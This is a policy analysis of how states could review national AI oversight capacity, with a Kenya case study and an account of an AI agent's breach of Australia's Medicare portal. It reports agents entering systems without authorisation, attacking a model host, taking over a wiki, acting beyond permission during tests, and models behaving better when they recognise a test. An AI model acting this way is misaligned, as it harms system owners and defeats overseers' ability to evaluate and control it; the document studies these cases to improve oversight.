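The World Internet Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the study. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference's staff. Outside contributors included people from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the British Standards Institution and Smart Africa.

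The researchers searched laws, official websites, company reports and other public documents for 130 yes-or-no facts about each country. They grouped these facts into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier on each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The tier depends on which facts are true, not on how many. For example, one indicator covers "red-teaming", or attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A country reaches tier A if its institutions have published red-team results for a specific model and test results for a complete AI system. It reaches tier S if it also has arrangements for assessing systems before release.

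For many indicators, a country can reach the top tiers only with records of action since 2024, such as officials handling an incident, so an unused law is often not enough. The World Internet Conference describes countries in tiers S and A as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows how often the 24 countries reached those tiers.

| Area | Share of assessments in tier S or A |
|---|---|
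| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability, including for AI agents and open models | 27% |

As in finance and aviation, countries are further along in building institutions than in doing the technical work. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for setting AI standards, but only seven had them for organising and funding the government's own AI oversight, and only five for controlling how AI systems are deployed, which includes being able to suspend one. Fewer than 40% had stable arrangements for red-teaming and similar tests, which depend on specialist teams, tools built up over time and steady funding.

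Even these figures may overstate what governments can do, because a country gets credit for work by its companies. The United States could reach tier A for red-teaming because of its developers' published safety reports, even if no American official could repeat any of the tests. A review of regulatory capacity would have to leave out what the regulated companies can do.

The study provides little evidence about lower-resource states. It covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and only three from the two lower income groups (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). On average, those three were about as ready overall as the upper-middle-income countries, and both groups were well behind the high-income ones. The three were especially weak in technical safety and evaluation. But India has a large technology industry and its own AI safety institute, so an average that includes it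 is almost no guide to readiness in Burkina Faso or Mozambique.

Relying on public documents makes this worse. The researchers chose countries partly by how much public information was available, which tends to exclude governments that publish little. They also recorded "no" whenever they found no evidence, though they acknowledge that an arrangement may exist without appearing in their sources. An inspector could ask the government to show any such arrangement.

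The World Internet Conference gives no country a total score in its study and warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking. This is sensible, because a desk search is too weak a basis for publicly shaming a government. It also means the study puts little pressure on governments.

### Laws in 20 jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked more closely at legal texts. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues chose jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models but matter as markets or rule-makers, including the European Union (EU), Japan, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya. They searched for rules on general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

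Eleven of the 20 had provisions in all four areas, but only 22% of the 382 provisions were in binding law. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them binding. Only two of those six require the company that built a model to evaluate it. One is in the EU's AI Act and the other is in South Korea's framework law, although the paper's abstract counts only the EU's. Ninety of the 136 allow the organisation responsible for the model or system to test it itself. Most name a type of test without saying what would count as failing it.

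Both studies found that incident reporting was weak. Only six of the World Internet Conference's 24 countries had stable arrangements for it, and ten of Schwab and colleagues' 20 jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. The second result looks better mainly because Schwab and colleagues used an easier test, which also counted recommendations and promises. The World Internet Conference put a country in tier A only if it had an official channel, a legal duty and a record of handling a real incident. The content of a reporting duty is a separate question from whether a state can test a model.

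Each study's criteria may favour the place the study came from. Schwab and colleagues based theirs partly on the EU's AI Act, and they admit this helps explain why the EU has the fullest coverage. Several of the World Internet Conference's indicators reward official filing and registration of AI systems, which are central to China's approach. Whoever writes the questions for a real review will face the same problem as the FATF, whose standards came from its richest members.

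Neither study measures regulatory capacity well. Schwab and colleagues recorded each body's powers, but not its staff, budget or technical skill. The World Internet Conference looked for budgets and training programmes, but not for people who could test a model. Together, the studies include only four countries in sub-Saharan Africa: Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. South Africa had no rules that met Schwab and colleagues' criteria, and its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026. The country had left the grey list six months earlier, so competent financial supervisors evidently don't guarantee progress in regulating AI.

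### What a poor state can already use

Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, often called an AI safety institute. Only India's is outside the high-income economies. The institutes study and test models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on an evaluation's results. It can demand information from a developer, run its own tests and restrict or withdraw a model. Even so, Schwab and colleagues cite a researcher who considers the office under-resourced for this work.

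Other countries can use some of the institutes' methods for free. Singapore publishes a testing framework called AI Verify and a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Britain's AI Security Institute has released its testing software, Inspect. With these, a small team doesn't have to write its own tools, but someone still has to run the tests, pay for the computing and understand the results.

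The institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya was a founding member, although it has no institute comparable to Britain's. In 2025, members ran a joint test of models in ten languages, including Swahili. Officials learn by working alongside experienced testers, so joint tests are probably the most useful help on offer, although most poor states aren't members of the network. The experienced testers benefit too, since Kenyan testers are much better able than British ones to notice that a safeguard fails in Swahili.

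The United Nations (UN) offers states evidence about AI and a place to discuss it. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reviews research so that a small ministry doesn't have to. The *International AI Safety Report* does similar work outside the UN. According to Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*, it is meant to give policymakers shared evidence without recommending policies. Poorer states can ask for help at the Global Dialogue, but it doesn't test models for them.

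Also in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. China proposed the organisation and has promised it will help developing countries build their AI capabilities. If the organisation paid for testing centres or trained evaluators, it could do more for poor states than the UN's discussions. But it is too new to judge, and a government can learn to build AI services without learning to check a model for dangerous abilities.

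### What reviewers would ask

A review of evaluation capacity could copy the FATF in grading laws and results separately. It might have four legal requirements:

- **Mandate:** a public body has the job of evaluating AI models and a budget for it.
- **Information:** it can require developers, and organisations that use a model, to hand over test results and technical documents.
- **Access:** it can test a model, or obtain a partner's tests, before hospitals, banks or ministries rely on it.
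- **Remedy:** it, or another authority, can order changes to a system or stop its use after a bad result.

Reviewers should accept any arrangement that has this force in practice. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence. If reviewers counted only statutes, they would underrate both countries and push others to pass laws they might not need.

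The review would also grade four results, each of which reviewers could check during a visit.

To check access, the reviewers would ask for the terms on which the authority last tested a foreign developer's model. They would ask how long the authority had, whether it could test the model with its safeguards switched off, and whether it had any access that paying customers lack. Independent testers already complain that access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks for testing.

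Next, the authority's staff would repeat a test from a developer's published safety report while the reviewers watched. Their result need not match the published one, because small changes in the instructions, the model's tools or the scoring can alter it. The reviewers would judge the staff on whether they could explain any difference, since a team that had only learned to run the software probably couldn't.

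The reviewers would then trace a bad result through the government to find out who received it, what they decided and how long they took. If there had been no bad result, officials would work through an imaginary one, much as health ministries practise for outbreaks. Finally, the reviewers would check whether the authority had recent results for the AI models that the country's public services use.

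Alongside these grades, the reviewers would publish how many people had run a test in the past year, how many had left, how much computing the evaluators could afford, and who paid for the work. The FATF's statements on Burkina Faso lacked such figures on capacity.

### Kenya under review

Kenya is a good test case. It had the lowest total score of the 20 on Schwab and colleagues' measure of economic, diplomatic and other national strength, yet it was one of the eleven with rules or plans in all four areas. None of Kenya's rules or plans was binding. It had a national strategy, a code of practice and a bill before the Senate.

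The bill would have created an independent Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the commissioner could have inspected premises, systems and records, required information from AI providers, summoned witnesses and imposed fines. The office would also have audited AI systems and kept a public register of high-risk ones. On paper, the bill comes close to meeting all four legal requirements.

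The Senate's technology committee rejected the bill in October, considering the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The most serious offences carried fines of up to 5 million shillings, about $39,000, or two years in prison. In December, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead 2026) reported that the committee had recommended waiting for a national policy before legislating. *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (Whitehead 2026) describes a separate proposal for defending the country against people who misuse AI.

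The table compares Kenya with Britain, whose institute is among the most experienced. Its entries are rough estimates of what reviewers would find.

| | Kenya | Britain's AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Only in the rejected bill | No mandate in statute |
| Information | Only in the rejected bill | Developers cooperate voluntarily |
| Access | Some legal basis in the rejected bill; joint tests through the network | Companies choose which models to submit |
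| Remedy | Only in the rejected bill | Cannot order changes to a model |
| Getting access in practice | Open models, and whatever joint tests provide | Yes, by agreement |
| Repeating a developer's test | Some experience from joint tests; unproven alone | Very likely |
| Acting on a bad result | Unproven | Can publish and advise |
| Up-to-date results | Unproven | Likely for the models it receives |

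Britain would do badly on the law and fairly well on results, whereas in finance countries usually do better on the law. It can get those results because developers want to work with its institute, but they have no obligation to do the same for Kenya. A company could also withdraw its voluntary access just when the institute had found something embarrassing.

Passing the bill would have raised Kenya's legal grades quickly without giving it anyone who could test a model. The bill required the commissioner to have a master's degree, but it could be in law or ethics. It left other staff's qualifications to later regulations, and the office would have had only the funding that parliament and donors chose to give. Techweez (2026), a Kenyan technology site, warned in March that new public bodies would add a lasting cost to a tight budget. If a review gave most of its credit for legislation, Kenya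 would have a strong reason to revive the bill and postpone the laboratory.

A hurried law could also hurt the wrong people. Many Kenyan developers adapt open models, which anyone can download, for farming, lending or health care. Techweez (2026) pointed out in April that the bill required audit trails for training data, which these developers don't have because they didn't train the models. Reviewers should therefore check who a law requires to produce the evidence and whether they could have it.

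A better first plan for Kenya would be smaller. The government could write testing conditions into its own purchases of AI, which takes far less legal work than regulating a whole industry. It could fund a permanent team of perhaps five people, keep them involved in the network's joint tests, and give one ministry clear responsibility for acting on their findings. Reviewers could return after a year to see whether the team still existed and whether its work had changed any purchase.

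### Too few assessors, and tests that expire

The FATF can recruit reviewers from thousands of bank supervisors, prosecutors and financial police around the world. Far fewer people have evaluated an advanced AI model. If a review covered 190 states every six years, or about 32 a year, and each state took five assessors six weeks, including preparation and writing, it would need 960 weeks of work a year, or about 20 full-time people. That is feasible, since ICAO has several times as many auditors. But these people would come from the same few institutes and companies that need them to test new models.

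Nearly all of them would also come from rich countries, so the process would hardly be peer review. Teams could include officials from poorer states who had taken part in joint tests, and these officials would learn a great deal from seeing how other governments work.

The national shortage of testers is harder to solve. Five testers for each of the 190 states would be 950 people, and AI companies could outbid most of the governments for them. Many aviation regulators already struggle to keep qualified staff, even though their inspectors' skills stay useful for much longer than AI testers' skills do.

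AI can take over some of the reviewers' paperwork. Five researchers mapped the 20 jurisdictions in under eight weeks, and a language model helped extract about 80% of the records. A researcher checked every one against the original text. Reviewers could therefore update the legal grades every year with modest effort and reserve their scarce specialists for watching the tests.

Reviewers would need to update their findings often. Schwab and colleagues stopped collecting data on 30 July 2026 and expected their findings to be outdated within months. Within eleven weeks, a Senate committee had rejected the bill that supplied much of Kenya's coverage. Technical tests can become outdated even faster, because a new model may solve every problem in an old test or have abilities the test doesn't cover. A team that earned a good grade in 2027 could be using worthless methods by 2028, but under a six-year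 cycle the grade would stand until 2033.

Medical laboratories can be tested without visits. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers to spot poor work. A review body could do this with AI every year by giving each national team access to a model with a flaw that only the organisers knew about. The full review could then stay on its six-year cycle and concentrate on laws, budgets and decisions. The exercise would need constant renewal, but one central group could do that for everyone.

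### Models that notice the test

Some AI models can recognise a test and may behave better during it than in ordinary use, whereas bank records stay the same when an inspector reads them. This undermines the most natural check in the review, which is to repeat a developer's test. If Kenya does this and gets the same reassuring result, the model may have behaved better than usual both times.

The planted flaw helps here because the organisers know the right answer. They could give teams a model that misbehaves only when it seems to be in real use, and see which teams detect it. Reviewers could also check whether an authority compares its test results with records of how the model behaves in real use. To do this, the authority needs information from hospitals, banks and other users, and a way to receive incident reports. Even a very good authority may miss a hidden problem, so a top grade should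 mean that it tests competently, not that the models it approves are safe.

Testing can also do harm. In July 2026, Britain's institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A review that pushed inexperienced teams into testing powerful agents on poorly isolated computers could cause the kind of incident it was meant to prevent. Reviewers should check a team's containment before asking to see any other test, and a state without secure facilities should leave dangerous tests to others.

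### Developers abroad

A government that fails an FATF evaluation can usually change its own laws and supervise its own banks. With AI, the company that controls the model is usually in another country. As Techweez put it, no Kenyan regulator can make a Silicon Valley firm open its code for an audit. Kenya has power over how Kenyan hospitals, lenders and ministries use the model, but that power doesn't give its testers a version with the safeguards removed.

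A grade for access would therefore partly measure bargaining power. The EU can threaten to close a huge market, which Kenya can't do. If Kenya got a low grade because a company in California had ignored its requests, listing Kenya would punish the wrong party. This would be worse if the grade had trade consequences, as it would under one proposal.

Responsibility could be divided as it is in aviation, where ICAO asks only aircraft-building countries about aircraft design. Reviewers could ask AI developers' home countries whether they require companies to share test results with foreign authorities and give them reasonable access. Kenya's grade would then depend on whether it asked for access and used what it got. Most of the burden would fall on the United States and China, which could refuse to take part. FATF members have blocked closer scrutiny of themselves when far less was at stake.

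Open models are an exception, since any team with enough computing power can download and test them. They are a good place for a new authority to start, especially where local firms build on them. If a model does badly in testing, nobody can recall it once thousands of people have copied it, but the authority can still keep it out of public services and warn the firms that use it.

### States that need only shared testing

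Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, doesn't need its own laboratory for testing AI models, and a review that marked it down for not having one would encourage waste. A general-purpose model has much the same dangerous abilities in Tuvalu as in Germany, so one competent test can serve both countries.

An AI review could let small states delegate most of their evaluation work, as ICAO does with accident investigations. A small state would still need a written right to receive results from a shared testing centre, two or three officials who could understand them, and someone with the power to act on them. Reviewers would examine the centre once, then check what each member state did with the centre's findings. They might ask an official to explain a real test report and say which public services its findings affected.

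Some testing would have to be done locally. Staff at a shared centre are unlikely to know how farmers phrase questions to a crop-advice service, or which mistakes in a benefits system would leave a family without money. Countries that share a language could divide this work, much as Benin and its neighbours exchanged aviation inspectors.

Sharing a testing centre carries its own risks. Schwab and colleagues note that in partnerships of this kind the richer side tends to set the agenda and the methods. A centre funded by Britain or China might concentrate on cyberattacks and biological weapons while its poorer members worried more about fraud in local languages. Members would need a say over what it tested, and a guarantee that it wouldn't withhold results that embarrassed the host country's companies. If the centre missed a dangerous flaw, so would every country that relied on it. A second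 centre, in a different country and with different funders, could repeat a sample of its tests for far less money than building 190 national laboratories would take.

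## How states learn of AI incidents, and how a review would test it

Even good testing misses some dangerous flaws, so a government also has to find out about AI incidents, in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. In June 2026 an AI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia is rich and has its own AI safety institute, but its government learned of the breach nearly three months later, when the company responsible sent an email.

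The company was OpenAI, which was running the agent internally without the safeguards its public models usually have. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of correspondence that a minister gave to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute, failed, and turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to run its own instructions on the server without a password. It read parts of the server's program files and took public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct effects minor.

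### Where the time went

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a search through "billions" of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
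| 15 September | The team confirms that the flaw in the portal is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber officials | 92 |

OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days. Its agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that, according to people familiar with that investigation, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face attack. The notice did not mention that an OpenAI agent had been inside an Australian government server five weeks earlier.

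After recording the Medicare breach, OpenAI took at least 29 more days to email the government. The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI had written at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The email described a "security vulnerability" and said that a model had already used it, but staff first checked whether the vulnerability existed, as they would for a tip from a hobbyist.

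Albanese disclosed the breach in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI then apologised, named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed, and set up a local taskforce (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The first notice, already late, was also incomplete, as OpenAI had told Australia about a sixth government site by 10 October (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry*).

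### Who had to tell whom

Australia's Privacy Act requires the organisations it covers to notify people affected by a data breach (OAIC, 2024). But this duty falls on the organisation that holds the data, in this case Services Australia, and it applies to personal information, which the agent apparently did not get. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says it is unclear whether the breach violated any Australian law.

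Newer laws elsewhere put the duty on AI developers. The table covers the main ones and a voluntary framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Must anyone tell an affected foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most capable models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
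| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of such models with revenue above $500 million | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | No |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not outside the EU |
| The OECD's common reporting framework | Nobody has to | Whoever adopts it | None | No, but a shared format makes it easier |

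California's law probably didn't cover the agent's break-in at the statistics portal, although it had been in force for more than five months and OpenAI is based in San Francisco. The law covers only "critical safety incidents". Most categories of these involve death, injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. New York based much of its final text on California's, so its shorter deadline may not help with a case like this.

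The EU's rules are somewhat broader, but they also leave gaps. In another incident in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the takeover fits neither category cleanly.

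A strict deadline would have helped Australia only modestly. If OpenAI had been required to notify the Australian government within 15 days of 12 August, the email would have arrived by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. With a 72-hour deadline, it would have arrived by 15 August, saving 26 of the 92 days. But no reporting deadline can shorten the time before a developer notices what its agent has done. To shorten that time, regulators would also have to require developers to monitor their agents, including those they use only internally.

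None of these rules would have sent the report to Australia. The AI Act comes closest to solving this in its separate provisions for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, which require the provider to report to the EU member state where the incident happened. If other laws worked this way, the government whose people were affected would hear first, wherever the developer was based.

### What Australia did next

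The government ordered a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked for advice on reporting thresholds, on who should alert whom inside government, and on what AI companies should have to share. On 10 November, less than seven weeks later, the government accepted all 18 recommendations.

The Australian review's recommendations on reporting are tentative. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of both cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intended. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) stresses that this creates no duty and sets no start date.

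Ministers went further than the recommendations. They promised a bill in 2027 and a regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that don't notify the government rapidly or don't allow independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the plan included people to investigate incidents.

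The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The defence minister said it showed that Australia had "really good" cybersecurity protections, but outsiders can't check this.

### What a poorer state could have done

If the agent had entered a government portal in Mozambique instead, the email might have gone to an address that nobody had read for months. Even if someone had read it, the ministry might have had no specialists to confirm the flaw and no contact at an AI safety institute. Few African governments could expect the response Australia got from OpenAI. Albanese could complain directly to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI then sent its chief strategy officer to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry, though Altman stayed away, as Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches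 but avoids full public glare*.

But the parts of the response that failed in Canberra are cheap to fix. A state needs one published address for reporting AI incidents, an official who checks it every day, including weekends, a deputy, and a list of people to phone. The International Health Regulations already require every state to have an office that WHO can reach at any hour, so health ministries know how to run one. Taking a compromised portal offline requires no knowledge of AI. Mozambique could confirm the flaw through an agreement with a partner's cyber agency, and by accepting the kind of briefing and evidence that OpenAI offered Services Australia.

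Poorer states could also question developers together. At the October hearing Anthropic, another leading AI developer, said that it had searched its records and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. A small state that asked for such a search alone might get no reply, but a regional organisation could ask every major developer to search for contact with its members' government systems, and could publish the names of those that refused.

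### What reviewers would check

A review of incident oversight could cover five things. The last column is a rough estimate of what reviewers would have found in Australia in autumn 2026.

| | On paper | In practice | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | A law says who must report, what and by when, and it covers foreign developers | Reports arrive on time | No duty specific to AI |
| Contact point | A named office with a published address | Someone answers, and the right officials soon know | An inbox checked once a day; nine days to reach the prime minister's office |
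| Investigation | Power to demand records from developers and users | Staff can work out what the system did | Staff confirmed the flaw within five days, but OpenAI held the agent's records |
| Sharing | Agreements with other states | Warnings go out and come in | A public notice on the Hugging Face attack, but no early warning of its own breach |
| Lessons | Serious incidents lead to a review | Officials can show what they changed | A fast review, unpublished; too early to see changes |

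Reviewers should give most weight to the "in practice" column, because the FATF's experience suggests that states will fill in the other column first. Australia could pass its bill in 2027 and go from no marks to nearly full marks on the duty to report, even if nobody checks the inbox for incident reports on weekends.

A simulated incident would test several of these at once. The organisers would send a notice to the state's published address without warning, perhaps at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. They would claim that an AI agent had entered a ministry's system and attach records of what it did. One senior official would know in advance that it was an exercise and could stop staff from shutting down a real system, such as a hospital server, in response.

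The state would have 24 hours to acknowledge the notice, and 72 hours to tell the ministry concerned, a minister and a neighbouring country named in the records. Within ten days it would send a short account of what the agent had done. The organisers would leave out one important record, and a good team would notice it was missing and ask for it. In the real case, Services Australia took about 36 hours to find the email and nine days to inform the top of government, so it would have missed the first two deadlines.

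The exercise would need no travel, so a small central team could run one in every country each year. Governments would probably watch the inbox more carefully once they knew about the tests, so in this case preparing for an inspection would do some good. In a harder version, the organisers would send no notice, but would leave traces of an intrusion on a dummy server and see whether anyone found them.

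### The penalty for honest reporting

If reviewers counted incidents, a state whose hotline received many reports would look more dangerous than a neighbour that had received none. Prompt reporting hurt South Africa in a similar way in November 2021, when its scientists reported the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus and many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. If a public list of weak AI regulators made investors or AI companies avoid the countries on it, governments would have a similar reason not to report incidents.

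The review body could therefore promise never to use a state's incident reports as grounds for listing it. Reports would go to a separate office, which would pass warnings to other states but not to the reviewers. Australia's "Limited Use" protections are a domestic model. They restrict how the government can use information that companies give its cyber agencies about an attack. One of the 18 recommendations is to give similar protection to AI developers and others who disclose incidents or near misses.

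The protection should cover the report but not everything it mentions, so reviewers could still find a reported problem for themselves during a visit and grade how the state responded. Otherwise a government could avoid all criticism of an unguarded system by reporting it every year. Reviewers should mark a state down for incidents only if it knew about a serious one and hid it.

Companies face a similar choice, and Australia's plans give them conflicting incentives. Another recommendation is to make it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model. A company that fears prosecution will have its lawyers read every notice before sending it, which takes time, and they may advise against sending it at all. The government could address this by barring prosecutors from using prompt reports as evidence and heavily punishing late or misleading ones. Prosecutors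 could still build a case from other evidence, so some companies would remain cautious.

### Withheld details and different definitions

Companies may stay silent about incidents they know of. OpenAI confirmed the German wiki incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had been aware of it for weeks (Nolan, 2026). Regulators can't rely on developers alone, so they should also take reports from victims of an attack and from employees, who should have legal protection. A review could compare the incidents developers reported to a state with those that journalists and victims found.

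OpenAI responded that it was "past time" to define standards for when it shares such incidents, Gizmodo reported. Until governments agree on a definition, the same event may be reportable in Australia, borderline in the EU and not reportable in California. The OECD's framework would help governments describe incidents in the same way, but it doesn't specify which ones a company must report. A simple common minimum would be to require a report whenever an AI agent enters a computer system without permission, whether or not it does damage. Developers could then report before they knew how much harm had occurred, and the Medicare breach would clearly have counted.

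A broad definition of "incident" could overwhelm a small office with trivial reports. The first notice could therefore be very short, covering only which system the agent had entered, when, and whether it still had access. Staff would ask for more only if those details worried them.

### Reports that help attackers

A criminal could use an incident report to repeat the attack. When OpenAI sent its email outlining how its model had got into the portal, Services Australia had not yet confirmed that the flaw existed. If 190 governments shared such reports in full, at least one would probably leak them. Developers could first send an alert without technical details, then give the details to a verified official over a secure channel. Other countries would get the details only if they used the same software or after the owner had fixed the flaw.

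Governments can also use security as an excuse for never publishing anything. After hackers stole the health and contact data of about 12.9 million Australians from the prescription company MediSecure in 2024, the Australian government published an outside evaluation of its response, the Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident*. It could also publish a redacted version of the 2026 review. Reviewers bound by confidentiality could read the full text and state publicly whether the government had carried out the review's recommendations.

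### When the evidence is abroad

Services Australia could examine its own server, but only OpenAI had the records of what OpenAI had asked the agent to do and what else the agent had tried. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has said reviewing its agents' activity costs more than $500,000 a day. A poor state couldn't pay for such a review even if OpenAI gave it access to the records.

Much of the work therefore has to happen in the countries where the developers are based. Those governments could require developers to keep agents' records for a fixed period, perhaps two years, and to search the records when a foreign government has reasonable grounds to ask. A home regulator could check the search on behalf of everyone affected, much as the country where an aircraft was built helps to investigate a crash abroad. The Egmont Group of financial intelligence units is another possible model.

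The most useful change, and one of the simplest, would be for California, New York and the EU each to require a developer that reports an incident to send the same notice to any government whose systems or people the incident affected. Most of the work would fall on companies that already have the information. As with access for testing, reviewers could then hold the developer's home state responsible for the notice requirement, and Mozambique only for what it did after receiving the notice.

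## A proposal to certify states and restrict trade with the rest

The governments that could require AI developers to warn Mozambique have little reason to do so, and no international body can penalise them if they don't. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed proposal for such a body. The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states whose oversight of AI met a minimum standard, and certified states would restrict trade in AI with the others. Trager and colleagues based it on the FATF, ICAO and the International Maritime Organization, which audits how states oversee shipping. The trade penalty is closer to aviation's flight restrictions than to the grey list, which is formally only a warning.

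### How certification would work

The IAIO would certify jurisdictions, not companies or models. If a company in Nairobi trained a powerful model, Kenyan officials would inspect the company, and the IAIO would judge whether those officials were doing their job. This is partly meant to protect secrets. Anyone who inspects a leading developer may learn how it trains its models, and the developer's home government would not want international staff to pass that on to a rival. National regulators can also act faster than the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which refers violations to the UN Security Council.

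Like the FATF, the IAIO would look at both laws and results. It would check whether a state had adopted the standards and could reliably enforce them, probably using a set of outcomes similar to the FATF's 11. Trager and colleagues leave the standards open, but they sketch a version in which each state would require three kinds of licence:

- for developing and releasing any model whose training takes more than about 10²⁴ calculations;
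- for companies that train such models, which would have to show good security and a record of compliance;
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to refuse unlicensed customers and report large training runs.

Certified states would block imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips, AI models and AI products to those states. Each government would apply the restrictions through its own laws, so the IAIO itself would not impose penalties.

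In the stronger version of the plan, a state would have to adopt these restrictions to be certified itself. Governments often let others break an agreement because punishing them is costly and another government might do it instead. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own access to every certified market, so enforcement would be the default. Trager and colleagues admit that this could make the system fragile. If a few key markets left, others might follow, and the restrictions could become voluntary again or disappear.

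A state that couldn't build a technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. The IAIO would do the technical work, and the state would impose any penalties. This would save the state the cost of setting up an agency, keeping its methods current and protecting sensitive data from hackers. The IAIO would also lend experts to states that wanted to build their own regulator.

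### The argument for it

The case for the IAIO depends on six premises:

1. AI can cause harm far from where a company builds it, so every state depends on other states' oversight.
2. Without common rules, states will weaken their own to help their companies compete.
3. States disagree about privacy and much else, but they can agree on minimum rules against threats to public safety.
4. An international body can tell whether a state applies those rules.
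5. States value AI trade enough to comply in order to keep it.
6. Enough large markets will shut out the states that don't comply.

AI harms can cross borders, as happened when an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government server. It is also reasonable to fear that states will compete by weakening their rules. Kenyan senators rejected an AI bill partly because they thought it too burdensome for a young industry.

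Agreement on minimum safety rules looks harder to reach. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Global Dialogue in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments apparently want help building capacity more than they want a safety standard to meet.

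Trager and colleagues cite two figures as evidence that such a body can work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers, and compliance with the FATF's Recommendations rose from 36% to 76%. Both are weak evidence, because better aircraft explain much of the fall in accidents and the compliance figure mostly measures states' laws. Trager and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to assess.

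To support the trade penalty, the proposal cites research which found that treaties with trade provisions are much more likely to achieve their aims. That may be partly because governments accept such penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. The restrictions would probably be legal, because world trade rules allow measures to protect safety and national security if they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. A ban on trade with Kenya would be hard to defend under those rules if a rich ally with the same faults were exempt.

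### Related proposals

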